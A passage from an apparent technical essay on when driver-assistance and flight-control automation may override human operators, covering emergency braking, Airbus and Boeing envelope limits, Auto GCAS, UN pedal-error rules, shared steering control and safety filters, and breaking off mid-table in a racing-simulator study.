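The result depends heavily on the assumed losses. If a missed intervention is only 10 times as harmful as false braking, even the low threshold roughly breaks even. At 50 to 1, it also roughly breaks even if drivers override mainly when false braking is most dangerous, such as when a lorry is close behind, so that each good override saves five units instead of one. Settling the matter requires studies of driver behaviour that show how often drivers override and how often they are right to.

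### Mistaken inputs and missing time

Raising the threshold helps only if mistaken inputs are weaker or shorter than deliberate ones. A startled twitch usually is. But a driver who means to brake and stamps on the accelerator by mistake presses it fast, to the floor, and for as long as they believe their foot is on the brake. Every reading the car takes matches a deliberate kick-down. Under the United Nations braking rule, the action is supposed to show that the driver is aware of the emergency. This driver is aware of it but wants the car to stop. Some carmakers fit separate software to catch pedal errors, which means overruling the driver.

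Software can also check whether the driver's eyes are on the road, whether the driver is also steering, or whether the pedal went down before or after the car began braking. These checks help detect a twitch more than a wrong-pedal error, since a driver can mistake the accelerator for the brake while looking straight at the wall ahead.

The other objection is about time. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a car that only warns with one that brakes by itself. Let *s* be the probability that the software recognises a dangerous situation, *d* the probability that it correctly notices the driver is not braking, and *w* the probability that a warned driver responds in time. The chance of preventing the crash is then:

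with a warning: *s* × *d* × *w*

with automatic braking: *s* × *d*

With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.6, the warning prevents 56% of the crashes and automatic braking prevents 93%. Whatever the values, braking can't prevent fewer crashes than the warning, because *w* is at most 1. The model assumes that automatic braking always works once it starts. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that when the software mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, needless braking does more harm than a needless warning.

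This defeats a strict version of the driver's authority, in which the machine must wait for permission. It is compatible with the UN version, in which the car brakes first and the driver objects afterwards, but the driver must object quickly. If the speed is too high for AEB to avoid hitting a car ahead, the UN rule requires a warning at least 0.8 s before emergency braking, provided the system can foresee the collision that early. For a pedestrian, the warning and the braking may start together.

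Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h automatically brakes at 8 m/s² when there is no hazard. If its driver needs 1 s to understand what is happening and another 0.3 s to complete the override, the car loses 37 km/h before the braking stops. A vehicle following 1 s behind, whose driver has not reacted, would hit the car after 2.6 s if the braking continued. With the override, and if neither driver did anything more, it would hit the car after 3.3 s. The extra 0.7 s may be enough for the driver behind to brake, so the right to override has some value, but most of the 37 km/h is lost before the driver can use it.

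When time is short, the argument from responsibility also counts against giving the driver the last word. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame a person who had almost no time to decide and act just because they formally held all the authority. A driver who has the last word but no time to use it gets the blame without the control, which is what Billings objected to.

### Limiting how hard and how long the machine may act

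Defenders of the driver's authority have a good reply to the problem of time. The machine's action can be made mild enough that a late override still matters. The United Nations steering rule limits emergency steering in this way. The function may start only when it detects a risk of collision, and it may steer only for a limited time. It must not take the car off the road or, in general, across a lane marking. On a side with no marking, it may move the car by no more than 0.75 m in a single intervention. That is well short of the 2 m needed to clear the obstacle in the earlier example, but the limit also makes a wrong intervention less likely to put the car in front of a lorry.

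UNECE defines controllability as the probability that someone can avoid harm once a hazardous condition occurs. Its rule for continuous assistance requires the system's actions, including those caused by faults, to stay controllable given the time a driver needs to react, and lists limiting the steering output as one method. This standard demands more than a right to override, because a carmaker has to show that the driver could use that right.

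A false braking intervention can reduce a car's speed by at most its deceleration multiplied by its duration. A limit of 1 s at 8 m/s² would cap the loss at 29 km/h even if the driver never reacted. However, a car that needed to stop from 80 km/h would still be travelling at 51 km/h when the braking ended. A carmaker could let the software extend the braking if it still detects the obstacle after the first second, but a fault that produced a phantom obstacle may well continue to produce it. At higher speeds, the staged braking described earlier is a better compromise, since it gives the driver time to object before the car has lost much speed.

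Billings's guideline against stopping pilots from exceeding normal limits has an exception for "truly compelling reasons". Billings also conceded that the relevant emergencies are so rare that evidence for either soft or hard limits is hard to find. A driver heading for a wall who means to brake but has floored the accelerator is a strong candidate for the exception.

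## The view that the machine may overrule the driver in grave danger

Billings accepted hard limits only for compelling reasons. Atkins turns that exception into a working rule, under which the operator keeps ultimate authority until the risk is grave, and the machine then acts only to restore a safe state. The rule lets the machine intervene because operator error is a primary cause of vehicle accidents, but otherwise leaves the operator in charge because people can improvise in situations that nobody prepared the automation for.

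The purpose of the override limits the machine as much as the threshold does. Under this rule, a car may brake hard to avoid a wall, but it may not then drive on, or keep control because the driver has shown poor judgement. Deciding when to act is harder, because Atkins requires the machine to act before the risk passes the grave threshold, so it must always rely on a forecast. In one of the aircraft cases Atkins studied, flight into the ground, the forecast can be very good because the terrain is mapped and does not move. The other case, a damaged or failing aircraft, is harder to predict because the software must also work out how the aircraft now responds.

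### Blocking a wrong action

The earlier comparison of warnings with automatic braking covers a driver who fails to act. In Inagaki and Sheridan's other worked case, the driver wrongly starts to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind in the next lane. AEB detects danger on the road before checking whether the driver is responding, but in the lane-change case the software first infers that the driver wants to change lanes, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear.

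If the lane is not clear, the software can warn the driver. It can also stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder, which Inagaki and Sheridan call soft protection, or disregard the driver's steering for a while, which they call hard protection. Let *i* be the probability that the software detects the intended lane change, *u* the probability that it recognises an unsafe lane as unsafe, and *b* the probability that the driver then gives up the manoeuvre. The chance of preventing the crash is:

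with a warning or soft protection: *i* × *u* × *b*

with hard protection: *i* × *u*

The value of *b* may differ between a warning and a stiff wheel, but hard protection does at least as well as either, for the same reason that automatic braking did. The model assumes that the two checks fail independently, but the ranking would hold without this assumption because all three kinds of support depend on the same two checks. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that letting the machine take authority can be indispensable even in human-centred design, although they accept that this breaks its usual principles.

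These formulas apply only to unsafe lane changes. Suppose drivers make 100,000 lane changes, of which 100 are unsafe. The software detects 90% of intended changes, recognises 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly classifies 2% of the safe ones as unsafe, and 70% of drivers give way to a stiff wheel. Hard protection then stops about 86 unsafe changes and soft protection about 60. But either kind also resists about 1,800 safe changes, and only soft protection lets the driver push through. If all those drivers pushed through, hard protection would be better than soft only if an unsafe lane change did more than 70 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That is easily true on a quiet motorway, where a blocked lane change delays the driver by a few seconds, but much less likely when a driver is swerving round a ladder that has fallen off a van.

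Inagaki and Sheridan end up closer to soft protection than their formulas suggest. They propose letting the machine take authority but also letting the driver take it back, partly because drivers in simulator experiments accepted automatic braking more readily than blocked steering.

### Hard limits at Airbus, soft limits at Boeing

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and move the control surfaces, so the manufacturer can decide what happens when a pilot commands a maneuver beyond the aircraft's safe limits. Airliners that let the pilot exceed those limits and airliners that don't have both been flying for three decades.

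Airbus chose hard limits for the A320, which entered service in 1988, and for its later airliners. One limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers raise the angle of attack to a maximum just short of the stall and hold it there, however long the pilot keeps pulling. If the angle gets high enough, they also command full engine thrust.

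The aircraft holds a bank, or sideways tilt, of up to 33 degrees when the pilot lets go of the stick. To bank more steeply, the pilot has to hold the stick over, and on release the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees. It will not bank beyond 67 degrees. This maximum follows from the load limit, which the computers set at 2.5 g when the flaps are up. To hold its height in a turn with bank angle *φ*, an aircraft must produce lift of 1/cos *φ* times its weight. At 67 degrees that is about 2.5 times, or 2.5 g, so a steeper level turn would exceed the load limit.

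Boeing chose soft limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel resists the pilot, who can continue the roll by applying more force. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back towards a gentler bank. Near the stall, the control column becomes heavier and shakes, but the pilot can still pull it further back.

Airbus uses hard limits so that the pilot can respond quickly. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get nearly all the climb the wing can give, without finding the edge of the stall by feel. Boeing uses soft limits because it holds that the pilot must be able to exceed the normal limits if the alternative is a crash, even if that damages the aircraft. Certification rules lend some support to Boeing's argument, since they require an airliner's structure to carry its limit load, typically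 2.5 g, without lasting deformation, and one and a half times as much, 3.75 g, without breaking. The pilot can use that reserve only if the limit is soft.

Both supporters and opponents of hard limits can cite the same accident. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 with conventional controls lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at around 5 g and landed with a damaged tail. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have made the pull-out longer, perhaps too long, but a hard limit on bank angle might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over. Accident rates do not settle the matter either, since both makers' fly-by-wire airliners crash very rarely and differ in many other ways.

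### Pulling up at the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into terrain. This can happen when high g-forces make a pilot lose consciousness, or when a pilot concentrating on a target loses track of height.

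The system tracks the aircraft's position and carries a digital map of terrain heights. Many times a second, it simulates one escape manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position, speed and attitude, in which the aircraft rolls upright and then pulls up at about 5 g. It compares this path with the highest ground nearby and adds a margin for errors in the map and navigation. As long as the simulated escape clears the terrain, the system does not intervene, however steep the dive. When the margin is nearly gone, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

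A rough calculation shows how late that is. A fighter diving at 30 degrees and 900 km/h (250 m/s) loses 125 m of height every second. Part of a 5 g pull only offsets gravity, which leaves roughly 4 g to curve the flight path upwards. The curve has a radius of *v*²/(4*g*), about 1,590 m, so the aircraft loses another 213 m before it is level. If rolling upright and building up the force takes a second, the escape has to begin about 340 m above the ground, or 2.7 s before impact. A system that acted two seconds earlier would take over at nearly 590 m, where a trained pilot may still be planning a good recovery.

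The Air Force requires the system first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and third to prevent the collision. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, words the second requirement strictly, saying that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Because of this ranking, Auto GCAS should not intervene if the navigation data look unreliable, whereas a system that put collision prevention first would pull up as a precaution. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would spoil their attack runs and might expose them to enemy fire. Auto GCAS has strong authority, but the pilot can still override it, according to Defence Blog.

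*Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with 12 saves, covering 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. AFRL counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Neither organisation dates its count, and the higher one is probably more recent. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes an early case in which video from the aircraft's head-up display recorded the system recovering an F-16 whose pilot had passed out.

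These saves are better evidence than most claims about AEB because terrain does not move, whereas in traffic the other car might have moved away before a collision even if AEB had not acted. An awake pilot might still have pulled up at the last moment, but the system waits long enough to make that unlikely. AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flight into terrain, but this is an estimate of what the system can do, and a dozen saves cannot confirm it without a count of the failures.

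### Ignoring the accelerator

Carmakers have applied the same view to drivers who press the accelerator by mistake. Acceleration control for pedal error limits the engine or motor when the car is standing close to an obstacle and the driver presses the accelerator suddenly and hard. UN rules now cover this system. According to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, Japan proposed the rules because its older drivers are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal.

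UN Regulation No. 175, on systems that suppress acceleration when a driver presses the wrong pedal, dates from November 2024 and entered into force on 23 June 2025 with 59 parties, according to the United Nations. *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*, a summary by Japan's transport ministry, describes the test. The car stands with the brake on, 1.0 m and then 1.5 m from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator to the floor. The car passes if it does not hit the obstacle, or hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would have without the system.

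Although the system has strong authority over the pedal, the regulation requires it only to make the crash less severe. A car accelerating at 3 m/s² reaches 8.8 km/h after 1 m and 10.8 km/h after 1.5 m. Cutting those speeds by 30% leaves 6.2 and 7.6 km/h, so the car would pass while still hitting the wall with about half the energy.

A revised version has been in force since 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026). MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* describes the revision and gives Japan's dates for making it compulsory. The revision adds tests in which the car creeps, rolling slowly as an automatic does when the driver releases the brake. The car passes these tests if it avoids the obstacle or limits its acceleration by the moment of impact.

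| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Passenger cars for fewer than 10 people, without a clutch pedal | Also goods vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes without a clutch pedal |
| Obstacles | Vehicles and walls | Also pedestrians |
| Car's motion before the pedal error | Standing still | Standing still or creeping |
| Compulsory in Japan for new models | From 1 September 2028 (imports from 1 September 2029) | From September 2030 |
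| Compulsory in Japan for models already in production | No date | From September 2032 |

South Korea plans to require equivalent devices in new cars from 2029, Asia Business Daily reports. Carmakers already sell cars with such systems, but as of May 2026 none had been certified under the UN regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a list from the parts makers' association.

The regulation marks a change of attitude at the UN. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022) records the first discussion, in which Germany's representative observed that such systems might override the driver. OICA replied for the carmakers that regulators had not yet accepted overriding the driver even for simpler systems such as AEB. Two years later they accepted it for ACPE. As a result, a driver can cancel automatic braking at 50 km/h under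 one UN regulation by pressing the accelerator to the floor, while the pedal-error regulation requires the car to resist the same press when it is standing a metre from a wall.

It is defensible to treat a hard press on the accelerator differently a metre from a wall than at 50 km/h. Few drivers have a good reason to floor the accelerator that close to a wall, so the press is probably a mistake. If it was deliberate, ignoring it usually delays the driver by only a few seconds, so intervening is justified even when the probability of a mistake is low. At 50 km/h a driver has more reasons to accelerate, and unwanted braking with traffic behind can cause a crash.

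Software still has to distinguish mistaken pedal presses from intended ones. *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* uses a driving simulator to compare how fast and how forcefully people press each pedal in ordinary driving, on the theory that someone who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will press it like a brake. According to SoraNews24's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents from gas* (2025), a car may lift the limit if the driver has recently braked, is going uphill or is using the indicator. However, the UN test starts with the brake on, so a car that treated any recent braking as proof that the driver meant to accelerate could fail it.

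The narrow conditions leave out many real pedal errors. Canada showed a UN working group 14 crashes that drivers had caused by pressing the wrong pedal, and the official report on GlobalAutoRegs notes that only a few would have triggered a system built to the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ACPE* (2026), summarising a later Canadian document, puts the number at none. The sample is small, but US crash-recorder data also suggest that such a system would miss many errors. Smith, Sherony and colleagues, in *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders*, found that over half of the errors came less than 2 s before the collision, too late for a warning to help much. Just over a quarter of the drivers pressed the accelerator to 99% or more, so a system that waited for a fully pressed pedal would miss most of the others. The study excluded hard acceleration from a standstill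 because it is often legitimate, so its figures mainly describe cars that were already moving.

Regulators are looking at a wider range of conditions. Canada has proposed research on obstacles more than 1.5 m away and on false interventions. Japan's car-rating programme plans tests with moving cars, from fiscal 2027 at the earliest, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置［走行中］シナリオの試験・評価方法の策定について*. A system that acts at higher speeds and greater distances will catch more mistakes, but it will also operate in more situations where the driver means to accelerate.

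### Why lateness works better near the ground than in traffic

Auto GCAS and pedal-error control can have strong authority without annoying many people because both wait until hardly any legitimate action is left. A pilot who intends to pull out of a dive has normally done so before the system takes over, so most of the pilots it overrules are unconscious or have not noticed the ground. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting also gives the system more evidence. Only a machine that acts directly can use this extra time, because one that only warns must leave the driver time to respond.

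Waiting to intervene is riskier on the road than in the air. A pilot's best way to avoid hitting the ground is to pull up, which is also what Auto GCAS does, so the pilot and the system can wait almost equally long before acting. A driver who can no longer stop in time may still be able to steer clear, but a car that waits until the driver can't do that either may be too late to prevent the crash, as in the earlier example at 80 km/h.

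Traffic also brings people close together all the time. Two cars that meet on a two-lane road at 80 km/h each are 44 m apart one second before they pass, with perhaps a metre or two between them as they do. One second before a head-on crash, their speeds and distance would be the same, and only small differences in position and heading would distinguish the two cases. By contrast, a fighter 2.7 s from a mountain will crash unless its pilot is about to pull up very hard.

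An escape manoeuvre is also safer in the air. A fighter pulling out of a dive usually has clear sky above it, whereas a braking car may have a lorry behind it. The Air Force had to account for other moving aircraft when it developed a second system, which prevents collisions between aircraft and which Air Combat Command describes as the next step after Auto GCAS. In that design, the aircraft share by data link which way each would escape, so that they do not dodge into each other. Cars in ordinary traffic have no comparable way to coordinate with the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around them.

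### When the machine's picture is wrong

A machine that can overrule its operator may do so on false information. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units sent short bursts of false readings for the angle of attack. The flight computers twice pitched the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling.

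Comparing several sensors, the usual reply to this objection, can still fail. The original 737 MAX software relied on one sensor, but the A330's compared three. It could filter out a single burst of bad data but failed when two came about 1.2 seconds apart. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions after take-off from Bilbao. The computers used the two matching readings, rejected the correct one and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet.

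A better reply is that authority should depend on the quality of the data. When Airbus computers detect that their sensors disagree, they remove some of the hard limits and give the pilot more direct control. The Lufthansa crew used this design deliberately, switching off air-data units to disable the faulty protection, and flew on to Munich. But the crew had several minutes and advice from engineers on the ground, while a driver whose car brakes for a phantom obstacle has neither.

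A machine can also override a person on a wrong inference without causing harm, if its action is safe in itself and the person can refuse it. Garmin's Autoland, a system for light aircraft, can choose an airport and land without the pilot. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency. A twin turboprop lost cabin pressure, and the system took over, as it should when thin air may have disabled the crew. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they let the system land near Denver, citing cloud, mountains and ice. Braking on a motorway is much less reliably safe than landing at a suitable airport.

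### Manoeuvres that nobody foresaw

The other main objection is that designers cannot list every legitimate extreme manoeuvre in advance. For example, a driver trapped on a level crossing with the lowered barrier a metre ahead may need to floor the accelerator to break through it. This is almost identical to a pedal error, and the driver could die if pedal-error control ignores the pedal. GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026) reports that the UN working group discussed unwanted interventions at railway crossings in September 2026.

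Designers can answer part of this objection by setting the limit beyond what people need. An Airbus would have allowed the 50-degree bank in Billings's example, because its limit is 67 degrees. This works where ordinary and reckless use are far apart. A limit can't separate them in a car at a level crossing, because a driver escaping a train and a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake both press the pedal as hard as they can. In that case the designer has to provide a deliberate override, such as a second press or a switch, and the driver has to know about it and remember it as the train approaches.

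A hard limit can also help in an emergency that few crews have practised. In 2009 an A320 struck a flock of geese after take-off from New York and lost nearly all its thrust. The captain landed it in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB found that the protections let him pull the stick fully back without any risk of stalling. It also found that the same software damped his commands in the last seconds, so the nose rose less than it should have for that stick position.

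## The view that the machine should correct the driver's command instead of replacing it

The software that damped the captain's commands over the Hudson carried out most of what he asked for and changed the rest, while he kept the controls. Some engineers want protective layers in cars to work the same way, so that a driver who makes a small mistake gets a small correction. One technique they use is haptic shared control ("haptic" refers to touch), in which the machine applies a torque to the steering wheel that the driver can feel and resist. The other is a safety filter, which is software that passes on the driver's command if it is safe and changes it if it is not.

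### Adding torque to the wheel

In haptic shared control, the torque that turns the steering wheel is the sum of two contributions:

*T*_wheel = *T*_driver + *T*_machine

*Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which describes a system for teaching people to drive racing cars, uses this formula. The driver feels the machine's torque and adjusts to it, and the total decides where the wheel goes. In a simple design, the machine's torque acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards an angle the software has chosen:

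*T*_machine = *K* × (target angle − actual angle)

The stiffness *K* sets how strongly the machine resists the driver. Suppose a driver wants to hold the wheel 10 degrees away from the machine's target. If we ignore the forces from the tyres, a stiffness of 0.2 newton-metres per degree produces a resistance of 2 newton-metres, or about 11 newtons at the rim of a 38 cm wheel. Most drivers would notice this resistance and overcome it. At 1 newton-metre per degree, the resistance is 53 newtons, slightly more than the UN steering rule allows for emergency steering. The driver has to keep pushing for as long as the wheel is away from the machine's target.

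At the highest setting in *Cyber Racing Coach*, the machine adds a further torque meant to cancel the driver's. The driver can still push on the wheel, but pushing no longer affects the steering, so the machine has replaced the driver's command. A weak setting leaves most of the steering to the driver, so it does least for someone who is looking at a phone and barely holding the wheel.

### Sharing control or taking turns

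A carmaker can use the same steering software for traded control, in which the software steers alone until the driver takes over. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) wrote up a debate they had held in front of students for ten years. The debate starts from six known pitfalls of automation, which Abbink argues come from trading control and are eased by haptic shared control. De Winter replies that shared control keeps several of the pitfalls and adds annoyances of its own.

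| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Abbink, for sharing | De Winter, for trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of awareness | The driver stops following the traffic or does not know which mode is active | Forces on the wheel keep the driver informed | The forces can be too faint to show whether the system is on |
| Deskilling | Skills fade without practice | The driver goes on steering | Guiding people's movements can hamper learning |
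| Unbalanced workload | Long boredom, then sudden overload | The work stays steady | Status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings add work |
| Behavioural adaptation | Drivers use up the safety gain, for instance by speeding | It happens, but designers can allow for it | Simulator drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with shared steering and 105.7 km/h without |
| Misuse | Drivers rely on the system too much | Drivers feel where its limits are | Serious failures are rare, and engineers learn from them |
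| Disuse | Drivers switch off a useful system | Nothing cuts in or out abruptly | Opposing torques annoy drivers |

Abbink cites a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, but all those who had handed over the steering left the road. De Winter answers that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that shared control hardly improves ordinary driving. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed from the lane centre by an average of 7.4 cm with the guidance and 8.7 cm without it.

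De Winter gives better estimates for emergencies, based on a simulator study by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues. In the study, the automation steered round a pedestrian, either alone with the steering wheel disconnected or by guiding the driver's hands. In some runs the researchers made it steer into oncoming traffic instead. If the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into traffic in 1%, De Winter estimates that 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions with automation alone, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Guidance leads to more collisions because it works only if the driver goes along with it.

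The estimate leaves out every case in which there was no emergency. In the invented fleet described earlier, two out of three interventions were false. Human control helps most in these cases, because a driver can stop a false swerve only if the wheel is still connected. The estimate is still strong evidence against relying on weak guidance when a pedestrian is in the road.

Abbink would not rely on shared control in emergencies either. He exempts AEB and automatic evasive steering from his argument because they act at the last moment and do what people cannot. De Winter calls this a debating trick that removes the counterexample, but the exemption is reasonable. The six pitfalls concern drivers who have handed over a task for minutes or hours, and drivers don't keep accelerating because they expect AEB to stop the car. The exemption does mean that Abbink's case supports shared control much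 more for lane keeping than for emergencies. His rule, like Billings's, also depends on who is responsible. Abbink wants the driver and the machine to share control as long as the law blames the driver when automation fails. Once carmakers accept responsibility, he would let control pass back and forth between them instead.

Petermeijer concludes that the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are. Traded control suits motorways, where software copes well and can hand back control with plenty of notice. Shared control suits busier roads, where the software will sometimes be wrong and the driver must correct it at once. In the most complex city traffic, drivers would have to switch off even shared control. No measurements support this hypothesis yet, and Petermeijer admits that there is little evidence for Abbink's central claim that keeping their hands on the wheel keeps drivers attentive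 to the road. In a track test that he cites, software guided a car uncomfortably close past a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which turned the software off, while drivers with shared control had to push against it, which was the response drivers preferred.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that supports part of Abbink's case. In a simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering. In each of eight assisted trials, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. With traded control, the driver could switch the automation off by applying more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque to the wheel. With shared control, driver and automation always steered together.

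Drivers who shared control reacted sooner, by 1.33 standard deviations, and kept a longer minimum TTC to the motorcyclist, by 0.35. They also needed less peak force. The difference in reaction time is less convincing than the difference in TTC, because George and colleagues used different signals to detect a reaction in the two modes. They regard their findings as preliminary, since the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university. The participants had also been told to expect failures, which occurred in every assisted trial, so they had little chance to become complacent. Drivers whose automation has worked for six months might do worse in either mode, and Abbink's argument implies that their performance would decline more under traded control.

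### Two good commands can make a bad one

Adding the machine's steering torque to the driver's has a flaw that adjusting the machine's strength doesn't remove. Suppose a crate lies in the middle of an empty road. The driver steers left to pass it and the machine steers right. Either would work, but equal torques cancel and the car goes straight into the crate. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in remotely operated robot arms, where blending two collision-free commands can produce a collision. Its safety filter is applied after the blending, so it checks the command the robot will carry out. Participants who operated a robot in virtual reality felt safer and reported less interference with this arrangement than with plain remote control.

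### The safe set

To judge a command, a filter needs a way to identify the situations in which harm can still be avoided. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, start from collisions and work backwards to find the situations in which even the best response cannot prevent one. All other states form the safe set, from which some available action can still keep the machine out of harm indefinitely. Another approach is to work out everywhere another car could be in the next few seconds and stay clear of all of it, but the paper explains that this is too cautious. The area to avoid soon covers most of the road, because the calculation ignores how one's own car can respond as the other one moves.

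Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, express this with a value function:

*V*(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) }

Here *x* is the current state, such as the car's position and speed, and *u* is a command. The function *g*(*x*) gives the current margin, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, and *f*(*x*, *u*) gives the state one time step later. *V*(*x*) is the smaller of the current margin and the highest *V* the car can reach at the next step. Because *V* at the next step is defined the same way, the formula accounts for every later step too. *V*(*x*) is therefore the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it acts as well as possible, and the safe set contains every state where *V* is at least zero.

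For example, a car is approaching a wall at 72 km/h (20 m/s) with no room to steer around it. The car can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop. At 60 m from the wall, *g* is 60 m but *V* is 35 m, because the car can at best stop 35 m short. At 20 m, *g* is still positive because the car has not hit anything, but *V* is negative because the crash is certain.

In this example, *V* can be written in one line of algebra. Computing it for a real car is much harder, because the work grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods typically work with at most six quantities. Engineers therefore train neural networks to approximate *V*, but they lose the mathematical proof that an exact solution would provide.

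### Late and full, or early and partial

A last-resort filter passes on the driver's commands unchanged while *V* is above zero. When *V* reaches zero, it replaces them with the safest action available. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) explains why engineers settled on this design. A controller that strictly follows *V* never lets it fall, so it would resist every approach to an obstacle, however distant. Switching it on only at the edge of the safe set avoids that.

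A barrier-function filter instead limits how fast the car may approach the edge. At each step it looks for the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

*h*(next) − *h*(now) ≥ −*α* × *h*(now)

where *h* measures how much safety margin is left and *α* is a number above 0 and up to 1. The value function *V* can serve as *h*. In words, the car may use up at most a fraction *α* of its remaining margin in one step. With a large margin the driver can do almost anything. As the margin shrinks the allowance shrinks with it, and the filter starts to trim the driver's command.

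In the example of the wall, let *h* be the distance that would be left after a full stop, and let the software check it 10 times a second. A driver who holds 72 km/h reduces *h* by 2 m between checks, which the filter allows as long as *α* × *h* is at least 2 m. If *α* is 0.1, *h* must be at least 20 m, so the correction begins 45 m from the wall. If *α* is 0.4, *h* must be at least 5 m, so the correction begins at 30 m. The table shows the results for a driver who never brakes, assuming that the brakes respond at once.

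| Filter | Correction begins | TTC at that point | Braking 0.1 s later | Braking 0.5 s later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, *α* = 0.1 | 45 m from the wall | 2.25 s | 0.8 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² |
| Barrier, *α* = 0.4 | 30 m | 1.5 s | 3.2 m/s² | 7.3 m/s² |
| Last-resort | 25 m | 1.25 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

The car stops in time with all three values of *α*. The smallest gives the gentlest start, but it also leaves 20 m of road on which the driver is no longer free to hold that speed. An alert driver who planned to brake from 35 m, which takes a firm 5.7 m/s², would find the car slowing 10 m before that point. With *α* at 0.4, the same driver would brake before the filter intervened. Any filter that corrects early will therefore correct some drivers who had the situation under control, which raises a milder form of the old dispute about when the machine may intervene.

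### 83 drivers at Silverstone

Oh and colleagues, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, compared both filters in a racing simulator. They recruited 83 people in and around the university, mostly without racing experience, and divided them into three groups of similar skill. Twenty-nine drove with the barrier filter, 29 with a last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. Each person drove a powerful BMW round the Silverstone circuit, with a slower Mazda on the track to tempt them into overtaking. They drove for five minutes unaided, ten minutes in their assigned condition and five more minutes unaided. The researchers told everyone that they might get AI assistance in the middle session, so that any effect of believing they had help would apply to all three groups.

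Both filters used the same neural network for *V*, which took more than three weeks to train, so they differed only in how they intervened. Both could change the steering, accelerator and brake, and arrows on the screen showed the driver each change. The barrier filter used an *α* of 0.3 and ran 30 times a second. In the wall example, that setting would start the correction at about 27 m, only 2 m before the last-resort filter would act. A learned *V* might not follow that formula, but the setting was far from the cautious end of the range.

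The researchers counted how often drivers left the track, how often they collided, and how often they did either. They measured agency, meaning how far the driver stayed in control, by how much the filter changed the driver's input. They measured comfort by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. After each session, the drivers rated their confidence, control, smoothness and satisfaction on five-point scales.

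| Measure in the middle session | Barrier filter against no filter | Barrier filter against last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All failures | Significantly fewer, near zero | No significant difference |
| Average change to the driver's input | Does not apply | 0.184 against 0.305 |
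| Share of the time spent intervening | Does not apply | 30.3% against 19.7% |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Jerk | No significant difference | Significantly lower |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

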